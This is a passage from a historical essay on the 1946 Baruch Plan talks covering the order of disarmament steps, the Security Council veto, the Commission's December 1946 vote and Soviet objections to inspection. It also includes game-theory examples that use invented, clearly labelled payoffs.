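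The ban also allowed fissile material and the plants that produced it, which was the gap Lilienthal's consultants had found in any treaty against bombs alone. The gap became clear in 1947, when the Commission argued over a Soviet amendment calling for the "destruction" of atomic weapons. The majority had written "disposal", meaning that countries would take their bombs apart and use the fuel for peaceful purposes. The Soviet delegate agreed that nobody should destroy the fuel, but the amendment made no provision for it. When the American delegate said that control of this fuel was the real issue, the Soviet delegate refused to discuss control apart from destruction. According to Wu, the members could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

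As written, Gromyko's draft would have let the United States keep Oak Ridge, Hanford and its plutonium, and go back to making bombs well before the Soviet Union could make its first. The Soviets were asking for less disarmament than Americans feared but more trust, because the United States would have had no way of knowing what was going on in Soviet plants. The Soviet Union itself acknowledged that an agreement on control might never follow the ban.

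When the Commission adopted its report at the end of December, Gromyko again asked for an early ban on atomic weapons, according to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The majority wanted a single treaty to cover both the ban and control.

### Wallace and the two cards

The sharpest American criticism of the Baruch Plan's order of steps came from Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce and a former vice president. He wrote to Truman on 23 July 1946, and the letter became public in September. Wallace argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had much stronger advantages in its stock of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers, and bases around the world. Yet the plan required Moscow to reveal its research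 and resources at once, after which Washington would decide whether to continue.

Wallace asked how Americans would have responded if the Soviet Union had held the monopoly and made them the same offer. He wanted a treaty to set when the United States would share its knowledge and destroy its bombs, either on fixed dates or once other countries had taken specific actions. He did not propose that it disarm at once. He also thought the dispute over the veto was irrelevant.

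Baruch protested that Wallace had misread the plan, and he was right that Washington would not simply have decided for itself when to move from one stage to the next. In his June speech, which Atomic Archive reproduces, he had proposed that the Authority's charter should fix the stages or the means of moving between them. The consultants had also required every country, including the United States, to share information about raw materials. But Wallace was right that nobody had given Moscow a timetable, and exchanging this information was hardly equal when only one side had bombs. A survey of Soviet uranium could also expose military secrets.

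The Americans objected to the demand that they disarm first for two reasons. If they destroyed their bombs before inspectors were in place, nothing would prevent the Soviet Union from making its own in secret, and nothing would offset the Soviet army in Europe. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it. In a speech in October, Baruch promised that the United States would destroy its bombs if the world joined a pact for security from atomic war, but asked why America alone should make sacrifices "by way of unilateral disarmament".

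The United States could have made a smaller concession, such as halting bomb production during the talks. Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, considered this in October after a private talk with the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev, but concluded that a halt would do nothing to make Moscow accept inspection. He inferred this from a single conversation, and the United States never tested it.

### The bombs in the meantime

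Officials in Washington had considered a gesture of this kind before the talks began. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves (1945) offered Byrnes a tentative answer to the question "what do we do with our bombs in the meantime". The United States would keep producing fissile material but announce that it was storing the material as bars instead of assembling it into bombs. Once an international inspection system was working, inspectors could check the bars, and power plants could use them later. The only drawback would be that the United States would need some time to prepare before it could use the material in a war.

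Turning its bombs into bars would have let the United States show good faith early at little risk, since it could turn the bars back into bombs if the talks failed. Even Groves, who was usually the most protective of the monopoly, endorsed the proposal. Neither the Report nor Baruch's speech included it.

The military's advice was less generous. In January 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff circulated a paper by their planners on the future UN commission. The planners favoured international control because the United States, with its industry concentrated in cities, had a great deal to lose in an atomic war. But they opposed any exchange of specialised technical information until satisfactory safeguards existed. They also opposed, for the time being, any exchange of information about raw materials, the kind of information the Acheson-Lilienthal Report would ask Moscow to disclose first.

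The planners saw that the United States could hardly forbid other countries to make bombs while it had bombs and was making more. It could either destroy its own or persuade every other country to make it the trustee of the bomb, with a right to attack unauthorised plants. The paper rejected the first course: "The United States should not destroy its bombs." The planners doubted that Moscow would accept the second, but thought it worth exploring as an interim measure.

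American officials still had no settled policy on the bombs two months after Baruch's speech. On 22 August 1946 his team met the American officers on the UN's Military Staff Committee, which advised the Security Council. In the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946), Admiral Turner observed that the public seemed to believe the United States had promised to destroy its bombs. He said the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy them and had only proposed to dispose of them under the terms of the treaty. This was a narrow reading, since Baruch had also told the Commission that his country stood ready to "proscribe and destroy this instrument" if the world joined in a pact.

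As General Ridgway understood the policy, the United States would give up its bombs only after every country had proved its good faith at every stage. John Hancock replied that the United States could not be the sole judge of that, and that the treaty would have to set out the conditions and who would decide whether countries had met them. General Kenney suggested that the Military Staff Committee decide, which would preserve the veto because the committee reported to the Security Council. Groves thought the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped.

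They also disagreed about whether there should be any bombs at the end. Kenney wanted the United States to hold a stock in trust for the UN. General Lemnitzer worried that a world without bombs would tempt a country to make one and use it. Another participant argued that abolishing all bombs would give everyone a longer warning, since a cheat would have to build one first. Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's advisers, tried to combine these views in a plan under which the United States would first hold the bombs in trust, then a UN force would possess them, and finally they would be destroyed.

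Hancock said at the meeting that he would probably need to give the Commission specific proposals on stages within three or four weeks, but the Commission never received a detailed timetable. The Soviets had their own reasons for suspicion, but they also asked when the United States would give up its bombs, and the Americans could not yet answer that among themselves.

Meanwhile the United States kept making and testing atomic bombs. On 1 July 1946, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, it exploded one over a fleet of old and captured warships at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It exploded a second under water there on 25 July. The Navy wanted to know how ships would stand up to atomic attack and had planned the tests well before Baruch spoke. The United States invited observers from the other countries on the Commission, including the Soviet Union. After the first explosion,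 a commentator in *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that it had undermined belief that American talk about atomic disarmament was serious.

The tests broke no promise, since Baruch had offered to stop production only at the end. They also used up a large part of the American stock of bombs. David Alan Rosenberg (1982), in *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950*, counted only nine in the middle of 1946. By 1949 there were more than 100, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, who also note that the Soviet programme continued throughout the talks.

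### The commitment problem

Even governments that want the same agreement can fail to reach it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why countries fight when war is costly and a bargain would leave both sides better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which one side would later gain by breaking the bargain and no higher authority can enforce it, so the other side has reason to refuse.

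The problem is worse when the thing given up is itself a source of power. Fearon's example was Finland, which refused in 1939 to give up some islands that Stalin wanted. The islands mattered little in themselves, but the Finns feared that the Soviet Union would use its stronger position to demand more. In 1946 the American bombs and the knowledge of where Soviet uranium lay were both sources of power. Whichever side gave its own up first would be weaker if the other then changed its terms.

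An example with invented payoffs shows how much trust such a deal requires. The numbers are not estimates of what either government wanted.

| Outcome | Invented value to Moscow | Invented value to Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides complete the plan | 100 | 100 |
| The other side breaks the deal | −60, if Washington withdraws after Soviet disclosure | −100, if Moscow cheats after American disarmament |
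| No deal | 50, from building its own bomb | 60, from keeping the monopoly while it lasts |

Suppose Moscow thinks Washington will complete the plan with probability *p*. Accepting is then worth 100*p* − 60(1 − *p*) to Moscow, and it should accept only if this is at least 50. That requires 160*p* to be at least 110, so *p* must be at least 0.69. If Washington thinks Moscow will keep its side of the deal with probability *q*, accepting is worth 100*q* − 100(1 − *q*) to Washington. This must be at least 60, so *q* must be at least 0.80.

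Both governments in the example would rather complete the plan than go without a deal. But Moscow will not sign unless it is at least 69 per cent sure that Washington is sincere, and Washington must be at least 80 per cent sure of Moscow's sincerity. If Moscow were only 60 per cent sure, it would refuse, and would be right to, even if Washington was sincere.

Washington might also be sincere when it signed and change its mind later. If having a map of Soviet uranium raised the value of its monopoly from 60 to 110, for example, it would gain by withdrawing. Moscow would face a similar temptation if it could secretly build the only bombs in the world after the Americans had destroyed theirs. Each government could foresee the other's temptation, and a promise made in 1946 could do little to remove it.

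Reversing the order moves the risk from Moscow to Washington. Under the Soviet draft, Moscow would disclose nothing before the Americans disarmed. If the Americans withdrew, it would still be free to build its own bomb, an outcome worth about 50 to it, so it would need hardly any trust to sign. But Washington would still lose 100 if Moscow cheated, and without inspectors it would have less reason to expect Moscow to comply. Under Baruch's order, Washington could stop with its bombs intact if it caught Moscow cheating early, and Moscow would bear most of the early risk.

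The example assumes that Stalin valued the completed plan more than having a Soviet bomb. If he valued the bomb more, no order of steps could have persuaded him to sign the deal and keep to it.

### Whether smaller steps would have helped

One remedy is to divide the deal into small steps. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1960) imagined two people who each promise a large gift to charity if the other gives too. Whoever gives first may be cheated, but if they take turns giving small amounts, each can test the other while risking only a little money.

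In the same example, a smaller first step lowers the trust each side needs. The minimum probability of completion a side needs is (value without a deal − value if betrayed) / (value from completion − value if betrayed). If Moscow opened only a few mines in the first step, an American withdrawal might leave it with 30 instead of −60, so it would need a probability of 20/70, or about 29 per cent. If Washington gave up only part of its stock and kept its plants, Soviet cheating might leave it with 40, so it would need 20/60, or about 33 per cent. These values are invented too, but a small enough first step could suit two governments that trusted each other very little.

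Robert Powell made the point more generally in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). When a country is about to lose power to a rival, the rival can offer it a larger share today but cannot promise to accept a small share after growing stronger. If future gains are valued as much as present ones, a deal fails when what the declining country can take by force now, plus what the rising one will be able to take later, exceeds everything there is to share. This happens when power shifts a long way in a short time. When it shifts slowly, the two amounts add up to less than the whole, because fighting wastes some of it, so a bargain is possible at each step.

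Powell's argument favours a gradual transition, but the United States had only nine bombs, too few to give up in many small steps, and going from a few bombs to none mattered far more than going from nine to eight. Small steps also take time. If the stages needed five years, as Groves thought, a treaty signed in 1947 would not have been fully in force until 1952, three years after the Soviet test.

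Acheson's hope that the first phase would reveal bad faith also had a weakness. A government that meant to cheat at the end would have every reason to behave well at the beginning, when cheating would gain it little and good behaviour would bring the disposal of the American bombs closer. An honest government would behave the same way, so the early stages would have exposed only the clumsiest cheats. The Americans could learn more from a stage that a cheat would find hard to accept. Unrestricted access to Soviet territory was such a stage, which was one reason to put it early, but an honest government with secrets to protect would also find it hard to accept.

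Knowledge was the hardest thing to trade in small steps, because nobody could take it back. If the plan broke down, the United States could turn bars of plutonium back into bombs or send troops to recover a plant on its own soil, but it could not make foreign scientists forget what they had learned. The consultants therefore wanted the United States to release a limited amount of theory in the Commission's first meetings, much more when the Authority began work, and the details of weapons research only at a late stage. The theory would rule out designs that did not work and let a rival carry out several tasks at once, which might save it a year or so, or perhaps no time at all. The rival would still need years to build the plants and learn how to run them.

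The Soviet Union could not spread its losses in the same way. It might reveal its uranium deposits one region at a time, but it could not make them secret again. After nine steps out of ten, it would have disclosed nearly all of them, even if the United States then refused to take the tenth. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would therefore begin by giving up secrecy it could never recover, while the United States would keep its bombs until last, even though it knew how to replace them.

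## Punishment without a veto and the vote of December 1946

A country might sign the treaty and then break it, whatever the order of the stages. Baruch made punishment for violations central to his speech, and by December 1946 his demand that no country be able to veto that punishment had become the most visible dispute in the talks.

### Five violations and no named penalty

In the speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive reproduces, Baruch asked for penalties for five acts:

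- illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb;
- seizing a plant or other property that belonged to the Authority or operated under its licence;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one.

Only the first of these offences required a bomb. A government could commit the fourth by keeping the Authority's surveyors away from a uranium deposit.

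Baruch wanted the penalties to be "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible", but left the signatories to decide how severe to make them. He called for an international law "with teeth in it", and suggested that the UN could punish individuals as well as states, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. The speech did not specify military force, but according to Wu's study for the U.S. Congress, Baruch privately recognised while the policy was being drafted that war might be necessary as "the ultimate penalty".

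The American delegation explained in a later memorandum that the Authority would make its own administrative decisions. If it needed help with a minor breach, the Security Council could support it by a procedural vote, which was not subject to the veto anyway. The five serious violations would go to the Council as threats to the peace, and the Council would choose the response. No permanent member, even one accused of the violation, could block the decision.

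The memorandum also cited Article 51 of the UN Charter, which lets a country defend itself against armed attack, alone or with allies, without waiting for the Council. The Americans suggested that the treaty might widen the meaning of "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for an atomic one. Depending on the wording, a secret plutonium plant could then have been a lawful reason for war, and no country could have vetoed the response. This weakened the Americans' own case for abolishing the veto, because abolishing it would matter least for the most dangerous violations.

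### War with or without a vote

When Baruch's team discussed penalties with Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's consultants, both groups unanimously opposed them. They were, however, willing to consider force. One of them had imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to seize an Authority plant. In this scenario, the other members would go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant before the ruler could make an atomic bomb. The consultants had kept this out of their report because they considered it a political matter, and Conant had told them at the outset to leave sanctions to the Security Council.

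Lilienthal conceded that the plan gave only a warning, but he and Acheson argued that no plan could give absolute security. In his memoirs, *Present at the Creation* (1969), Acheson objected that only the United States could have punished the Soviet Union swiftly, so Moscow would see the clause as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance behind an American threat of war. The columnist Walter Lippmann also thought Baruch was wrong, because punishing a great power meant fighting it, whatever the voting rules. Wallace, in his July letter to Truman, reasoned that once a country had broken the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war.

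In *Atomic Power*, a January 1947 column, the journalist Joseph Harsch reported much the same view from an unnamed official close to the talks. The official said that if inspectors found a secret atomic arms plant in a big country, the discovery itself would begin the war, and any action would have to come before the Council could vote. Without a veto, the Council could approve the action afterwards and make it a formal act of the UN. The official thought this worth having, but would not worry much about it either way if the Authority itself was created.

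Baruch's main answer was that avoiding the subject of punishment would mislead people. He told the Commission that it would be "a deception, to which I am unwilling to lend myself". He thought the American people should know how little time the warning would give them, which he put at between three months and a year. His delegation added that the proposal left the Charter's veto intact, since the proposal covered only atomic energy and countries would accept it freely by signing the treaty.

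Baruch was right that people might have thought themselves safer than they were if they were told only that the Authority would own the dangerous plants. But his clause could also mislead them. Without a veto, the Council could vote for punishment, but there was no guarantee that it would, or that any government would then send troops. The Council had no forces of its own, and on 14 December 1946 the General Assembly was still urging it to speed up the arrangements for the troops promised in the Charter.

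Baruch had little support for the clause among other officials. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, although General Spaatz of the air forces favoured them. In late June, after the speech, James E. Doyle, an assistant in the State Department, advised Acheson that it was unwise "even to branch out to the enforcement problem now" (Doyle, 1946, *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*). He wanted the talks to deal first with what an authority would do. But Truman had approved both the penalties and the ban on the veto before Baruch spoke, and members of the Senate's atomic energy committee had seemed to welcome the plan.

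### What the veto meant to Moscow

Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to accept an exception to the veto, which the United States had itself insisted on when governments negotiated the Charter in 1945. American experts had looked for a way to let the Security Council act against the wishes of at least one great power. They gave up because the administration would not let the UN order American troops into action without American consent, and did not expect Congress to allow it either.

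The exception applied equally to all five permanent members, but the Soviet Union would have lost far more by it. The Council needed seven of its eleven votes for a decision, so a country without a veto could block one only if at least five members did not vote in favour. In 1946 the Soviet Union could count on its own vote and Poland's. The United States could expect four other members to side with it if it was accused of a violation, so it would have kept most of the protection it was offering to give up. The balance in the General Assembly was similar. The Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) reported home that on 13 December the Assembly passed an Australian resolution on the use of the veto by 36 votes to 6, with the Soviet bloc casting the six votes against.

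Gromyko said in July that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations whom Wu quotes, thought the proposal for punishment without a veto was legally harmless but politically alarming. The Charter rested on the idea that the great powers would stay united, and to Moscow the proposal looked like an American decision to attack the basis of the postwar settlement.

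Gromyko accepted the idea of punishing violators. His draft convention had mentioned only the laws that each country would pass against them, and other delegates took him to mean that there would be no international action. According to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946), he told a private committee meeting on 31 July that they had misinterpreted him, and that the Security Council should take international action against violators and impose sanctions if necessary.

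After this, both governments agreed that the Council should punish violations, but they disagreed over whether a permanent member could veto the punishment. Under Gromyko's version, the Soviet Union and the United States could each block sanctions against themselves or any country they chose to protect, and Washington worried most about Soviet violations. Baruch's version legally allowed sanctions against a great power, but if Acheson and Lippmann were right, enforcing them would have meant a war that the power's opponents could have started anyway.

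### Six months in committee

The Commission began by hearing governments' views at three meetings in June. At a news conference on 20 June, Truman endorsed everything in Baruch's proposal but said that "of course there will be negotiation on it" (Truman, 1946, *The President's News Conference*).

In early July a small sub-committee of Australia, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Mexico met five times, informally and without voting. Its chairman, the Australian foreign minister Herbert Evatt, presented a paper arguing that control needed an international agency, and that the agency could not come under the Security Council's jurisdiction, according to a cable from the Australian delegation. Delegates had been confusing how the Security Council should vote on enforcement with how the agency should settle its own administrative business, and on 11 July Evatt separated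 the two questions, according to another Australian cable. The Soviet Union later gave way on voting in the agency but not in the Council.

Evatt reported on 12 July that the members had to resolve three differences before they could draft a plan: whether to ban the bomb separately or as part of a system of control, what kind of control to have, and how it should relate to the UN. Most of the sub-committee preferred to combine the ban and control in a single system, according to the Australian delegation. The members then set up committees on control, law and science, after what the delegation called a "protracted tussle" with Gromyko, who kept returning to his own proposals.

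The control committee, Committee 2, soon reached deadlock. On 24 July Gromyko told it that the Soviet Union could not accept the American plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) places his statement in a closed meeting of the Security Council, but the UN Atomic Energy Commission listed a meeting of Committee 2 on that date. A week later Alexandre Parodi, the French delegate, complained that the committee had so far found only obstacles. He proposed asking the scientists whether effective control was possible, and the committee agreed. It met once more, on 6 August, and then waited for their answer.

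The scientists met almost daily and kept politics out of their discussions. They finished a draft by the end of August and adopted it unanimously on 26 September, although the Soviet member noted that it rested on limited information, which made most of its conclusions hypothetical. They found no scientific reason to suppose that effective control was technically impossible, but declined to say whether it was politically possible, which was what the delegates disagreed about.

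Even so, their report got the talks moving again. From 15 October, Committee 2 met informally about twice a week and worked through the industry from mines to reactors, asking what safeguard each step needed. It had a draft by 13 December. The delegates made more progress in these meetings than in any other part of the negotiation, but they did so by setting aside the veto, the order of stages and the date for disposing of the American bombs.

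### Arguments for an audience

On 29 October Molotov took the dispute to the General Assembly, where he attacked the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve the American monopoly and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with bombs of their own. He then proposed a general reduction of armaments, whose first aim would be to ban atomic weapons, and challenged other delegations to say where they stood. Two days later the Australian delegation told its government that the Soviet Union meant to make disarmament a leading issue.

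A government that opposed the resolution would seem to be against disarmament, while one that supported it would be endorsing the ban that Moscow wanted first. The resolution was also awkward for the Americans, because in the spring Baruch himself had wanted to negotiate on all weapons, and Byrnes had told him it would be "a serious mistake".

The American reply was just as tactical. On 8 November Acheson discussed it with Hancock and Lindsay of Baruch's team. According to *Memorandum of Conversation, by Mr. Franklin A. Lindsay* (1946), Acheson agreed that they should begin with "a direct attack" rather than try to amend Molotov's resolution. They would argue that the Soviet Union could hardly be sincere about disarming where it was strong when it had refused to disarm in the atomic field, where it was weakest.

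At the same meeting they discussed how the Commission should report. Hancock and Lindsay suggested one document that everyone could accept, setting out what all the members agreed on, what the United States and its friends supported, and where the Soviet Union and Poland stood. They liked this form because it would highlight the differences. But they also hoped it would spare the Soviets from rejecting the American proposals in public, leaving them free to change their minds later.

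Lindsay's notes show that American officials were thinking about public opinion and still wanted to leave Moscow a way back. Soviet intentions are harder to judge from public moves alone. Molotov's resolution could have been both sincere and useful. But he introduced it in front of the whole Assembly while Committee 2 was quietly making progress on safeguards, which a government interested mainly in an agreement had little reason to do.

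### The text of 5 December

On 13 November the Commission had decided to report to the Security Council by 31 December, when three of its members would lose their seats. Baruch used the deadline to press for a decision. On 5 December he presented findings and recommendations for the Commission to adopt. These went further than the document his aides had described to Acheson, because they recommended the American position outright, including the ban on the veto.

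Gromyko sent the foreign ministry in Moscow a translation of the proposals on 16 December (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). The next day he told the Commission that he needed more time to study them, and stopped taking part in the debate. Baruch's supporters saw this as stalling. The date of the telegram suggests the request may have been partly genuine, although Molotov had been in New York for much of the autumn and could have seen the text there.

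On 20 December the Commission approved the principles of Baruch's text. It told its Working Committee to make the wording consistent with the disarmament resolution that the General Assembly had passed unanimously six days earlier. The Soviet delegate attended the committee's meeting on 27 December but said he was not taking part. The other delegates agreed on nearly everything except the passages about the veto.

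Under Baruch's text, as Gromyko translated it, the permanent members were to agree not to use the veto to protect a violator. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, for the *New York Herald Tribune*, that several delegations tried to find wording that would have the same effect without the word "veto". The final version kept the word, in quotation marks, and stated that a wilful violator would have "no legal right, by 'veto' or otherwise" to escape the consequences. It no longer specified how the great powers should vote, but they would still be unable to block punishment.

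The Commission also adopted a Mexican amendment that barred governments from using a veto to obstruct the Authority's own work or its inspections. It added a reminder, missing from the text that Gromyko had cabled, that a violation might be grave enough to justify self-defence under Article 51. The Commission still named no penalties. The treaty would have to define the international crimes and set the punishments for the people and countries that committed them.

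### Ten votes to none

The Commission met at Lake Success, New York, on 30 December. Gromyko spoke first, in English instead of his usual Russian, and gave every delegate a copy of his remarks. According to the Australian delegation's summary that evening, he made three objections: the report did not place control under the Security Council, its veto clauses amounted to rewriting the Charter, and a ban on atomic weapons should come first. The Australian delegate answered that Evatt had identified the same three problems in July, and that the Soviet Union wanted to go back to the beginning.

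The Assembly's December resolution gave some support to Gromyko's first objection, since it called for a control system "within the framework of the Security Council". The Commission had written only that the agency should be within the United Nations. But the same paragraph of the resolution said that the control bodies would take their powers from the treaty that created them, which suited the Americans. The Assembly passed the resolution unanimously partly because each side could find its own position in it.

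In the same speech Gromyko made a concession, calling it "indisputable" that the control and inspection bodies should work by their own rules and decide by majority "in appropriate cases". Molotov had already accepted this during the Assembly's debates. The Soviet Union was therefore defending a veto only over sanctions and no longer over the Authority's daily work, which Evatt had separated from the Council's voting in July.

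Bechhoefer believed that Baruch missed a chance here to ask which cases were "appropriate". He thought the question would have moved the argument from the veto to the Authority's powers, a much less sensitive subject, and might have forced Moscow to explain its own plan. Wu's study for Congress dates this chance to a Soviet amendment of 1947, after Baruch had resigned. But Gromyko had used almost the same words on 30 December 1946 with Baruch present, and Baruch responded by moving that the Commission adopt the report.

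Delegates made a few last attempts at compromise. The Dutch delegate suggested voting on the veto clauses separately, then dropped the idea. Oscar Lange of Poland proposed that the chairman pass on members' reservations with the report. The Commission adopted the report at 3.27 in the afternoon by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss and the Australian cable give the same date and count. The report is dated 31 December, the deadline for sending it to the Council.

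The vote must have taken place in the Commission, because twelve countries took part and the Security Council, where some accounts place it, had only eleven members. A Soviet vote against the report would not have blocked it in the Commission.

In his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal." It also showed how few friends the Soviet Union had on the Commission, and it committed nobody to anything. Baruch left on 4 January 1947, saying that his task was complete. Time's *Atomic Diplomacy* observed that the Security Council would now have to face the veto question. By mid-February the Council was discussing the report (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947). In June 1948 the United States asked the Council to approve the majority's plan, and the Soviet Union vetoed it.

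## Inspection, secrecy and access to Soviet territory

The Security Council could not punish a violation until someone found it, so the Authority's staff would have needed to enter mines, plants and open country in every member state. The Soviet Union stood to lose more from inspection than the United States did, because it kept most foreigners out and had no bomb to deter an attack. Even so, its position on inspection shifted between October 1946 and June 1947, and it eventually offered a system much like the one that now covers most of the world's civilian nuclear plants.

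### What the Authority's staff could see

In its December 1946 report, the UN Atomic Energy Commission recommended that the treaty give the Authority's representatives "unimpeded rights of ingress, egress, and access" throughout every member country, without interference from national or local officials. The staff would guard the plants that governments had declared and search for undeclared ones.

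At declared plants, the Commission asked for more control where the material was more dangerous.

| Kind of site | What the Commission thought necessary |
|---|---|
| Uranium mines and mills | Guards and inspectors with unrestricted access, who would do their own weighing and chemical analysis |
| Refineries and chemical plants | The same, with the right to shut a plant down, clean it out and count the material |
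| Small research reactors | A licence and periodic visits |
| Larger reactors | Supervision of design and construction, then inspection, supervision or management according to size and type |
| Separation plants, and plants extracting plutonium from larger reactors | Managers appointed by the Authority and answerable to it |

The Authority had to manage the most dangerous plants itself because measurements could not reliably reveal theft. An inspector can check for theft by drawing up a material balance, which compares what enters a plant with what leaves it or stays inside. The Commission found that this method was not yet reliable for separation plants, reactors or extraction plants. If a hypothetical plant handled 600 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements could be wrong by 1 per cent, 6 kilograms, about the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, could go missing and look like an error.

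To find undeclared plants, the Authority would have surveyed countries from the ground and the air, collected reports from governments, and used this information to decide where to search. The Commission thought that mines, reactors and separation plants had features that would help inspectors detect them. A few pounds of fuel required many tons of ore, and the American reactor site at Hanford covered 600 square miles. Hidden refineries would be harder to find, and a hidden bomb workshop almost impossible. Inspectors would therefore have had to detect the work before the material reached a workshop, which meant searching large areas.

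The Commission said that the treaty should define these rights "very carefully" to prevent misuse, but did not try to define them. It also assumed that the Authority's staff would be loyal to the Authority and discreet about what they learned, which the Soviet government had good reason to doubt.

### What access would have exposed

Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had been scientific adviser to the French delegation on the Commission, wrote in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) that the Soviet Union was relying on secrecy about the location of its military and industrial sites to protect it from a possible American atomic attack. The United States had so few bombs that it could not risk wasting any on the wrong target, so a good map of Soviet industry would have made each bomb more useful.

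The crew of an aircraft surveying Soviet territory for uranium could also have photographed railways, airfields and factories. A similar survey would have done the United States much less harm, because Washington had already announced where Oak Ridge and Hanford were, and the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to drop on them.

The survey would also have shown how much uranium the Soviet Union had. Groves estimated that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed they had little good ore. If surveyors had confirmed the shortage, the US government would have known that it could safely wait.

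Inspectors would have found the Soviet bomb programme as well. The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow in the last week of December 1946, days before the Commission voted on its report. Either fear of attack or a wish to hide the programme would have led the Soviet government to keep inspectors out, so the refusal alone does not show which motive mattered more.

### What the scientists meant by feasible

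In September 1946 the Commission's Scientific and Technical Committee found control technically feasible, but it had only published information to work from, which meant pre-war physics and what governments had released since Hiroshima. It warned that someone might have kept a major discovery secret. Within these limits, the committee was hopeful about safeguards at mines. It thought plants making concentrated fuel needed particular attention because their product could go straight into bombs.

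*Towards Atomic Control* (The Spectator, 1946) noted that a Soviet representative, Alexandrov, had signed the report. It described this as the first sign that Moscow might be moving away from Gromyko's position of June, though Moscow had put only a "little toe" on a very long ladder.

The scientists had considered whether a control system could keep track of uranium and the fuel made from it. They had not considered what a government would risk by admitting inspectors, which they regarded as a political question. For the Soviet Union it was also a military question. The technical answer depended on it too, because the safeguards would work only with the access that Moscow feared.

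### A model of the trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even when both would save money, because inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is insufficient because enough inspectors could catch any cheating.

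The model has one state that might arm and another that wants to stop it. In each round, the second state either starts a conflict (a war or an arms race) or offers a settlement of their dispute. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to pay for a secret attempt to arm. The table lists the model's terms with invented example values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
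|---|---|---|
| δ | How much the next round counts compared with this one | 0.9 |
| k | Cost of one secret attempt to arm | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that the attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the inspecting state detects the attempt | to be found |
| W | What conflict is worth to the arming state once it has the weapon | 6 |
| N | What the arming state gets without a deal | 3 |
| P | What it gets if caught cheating | 3 |
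| S | Extra value that the deal creates for the two to share | 0.53 |
| A | What conflict is worth to the inspecting state, given what its inspectors have learned | 5 before inspection |

A deal has to meet a transparency requirement, under which secret cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

The right-hand side is the arming state's expected gain from one attempt, and the left-hand side is its expected loss, since the deal ends if the attempt succeeds and the weapon becomes known, or if it fails and inspectors detect it. With the invented values, τ must be at least about 0.29, so inspectors need to catch roughly three attempts in ten.

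The deal also has to meet a security requirement, under which neither state would do better by breaking it openly:

1 + δA + δ[λW + (1 − λ)N] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left-hand side is the sum of the value of the current round, what the inspecting state could get by using its new information in a conflict, and what the other state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. The right-hand side is the total value of lasting peace, which is 10 here. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of the benefits will satisfy both states. If inspection raises A from 5 to 6, the left-hand side is 9.27 and a deal is possible, but if it raises A to 7, the left-hand side is 10.17 and no deal will hold, no matter how well the inspectors detect cheating.

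Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, some level of inspection would always support a deal, even if cheating was very tempting. Too little inspection fails the transparency requirement, and too much may fail the security requirement. When the trade-off is severe, no level of inspection meets both.

### The model applied to 1946

Coe and Vaynman's model fits much of the dispute, though their article does not discuss the Baruch Plan. The plan required a great deal of transparency because, after American disarmament, a country that cheated would have had the only atomic bombs in the world. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of zero weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a cheat has more to gain. The United States also had no satellites and could see little of the Soviet Union without Soviet help.

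The security requirement was also hard to meet, because the United States had bombs and needed targets. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst in states where the government controls the press and the military runs the sites, since inspectors there come across many other secrets. They consider fissile material plants relatively easy to inspect, because they are large, few and slow. On this reasoning, Moscow could have opened a few declared plants at moderate risk, but letting inspectors search the whole country for hidden ones would have been far more dangerous.

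Coe and Vaynman suggest, as one remedy, a neutral inspector who reports only whether a country is complying. The Authority's international staff might have filled this role. But both sides have to trust such a body, and it has to keep spies out. In the 1990s the CIA reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq to help people plotting against Saddam Hussein. In 1946 most countries on the Commission sided with the United States, so Moscow had reason to fear similar misuse of inspections.

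The basic model fits 1946 imperfectly because it has only one state that might arm, while in 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was building it. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article extends the model to two arming states and finds much the same result, that there is no deal if inspection is too dangerous for either of them.

### What later evidence adds

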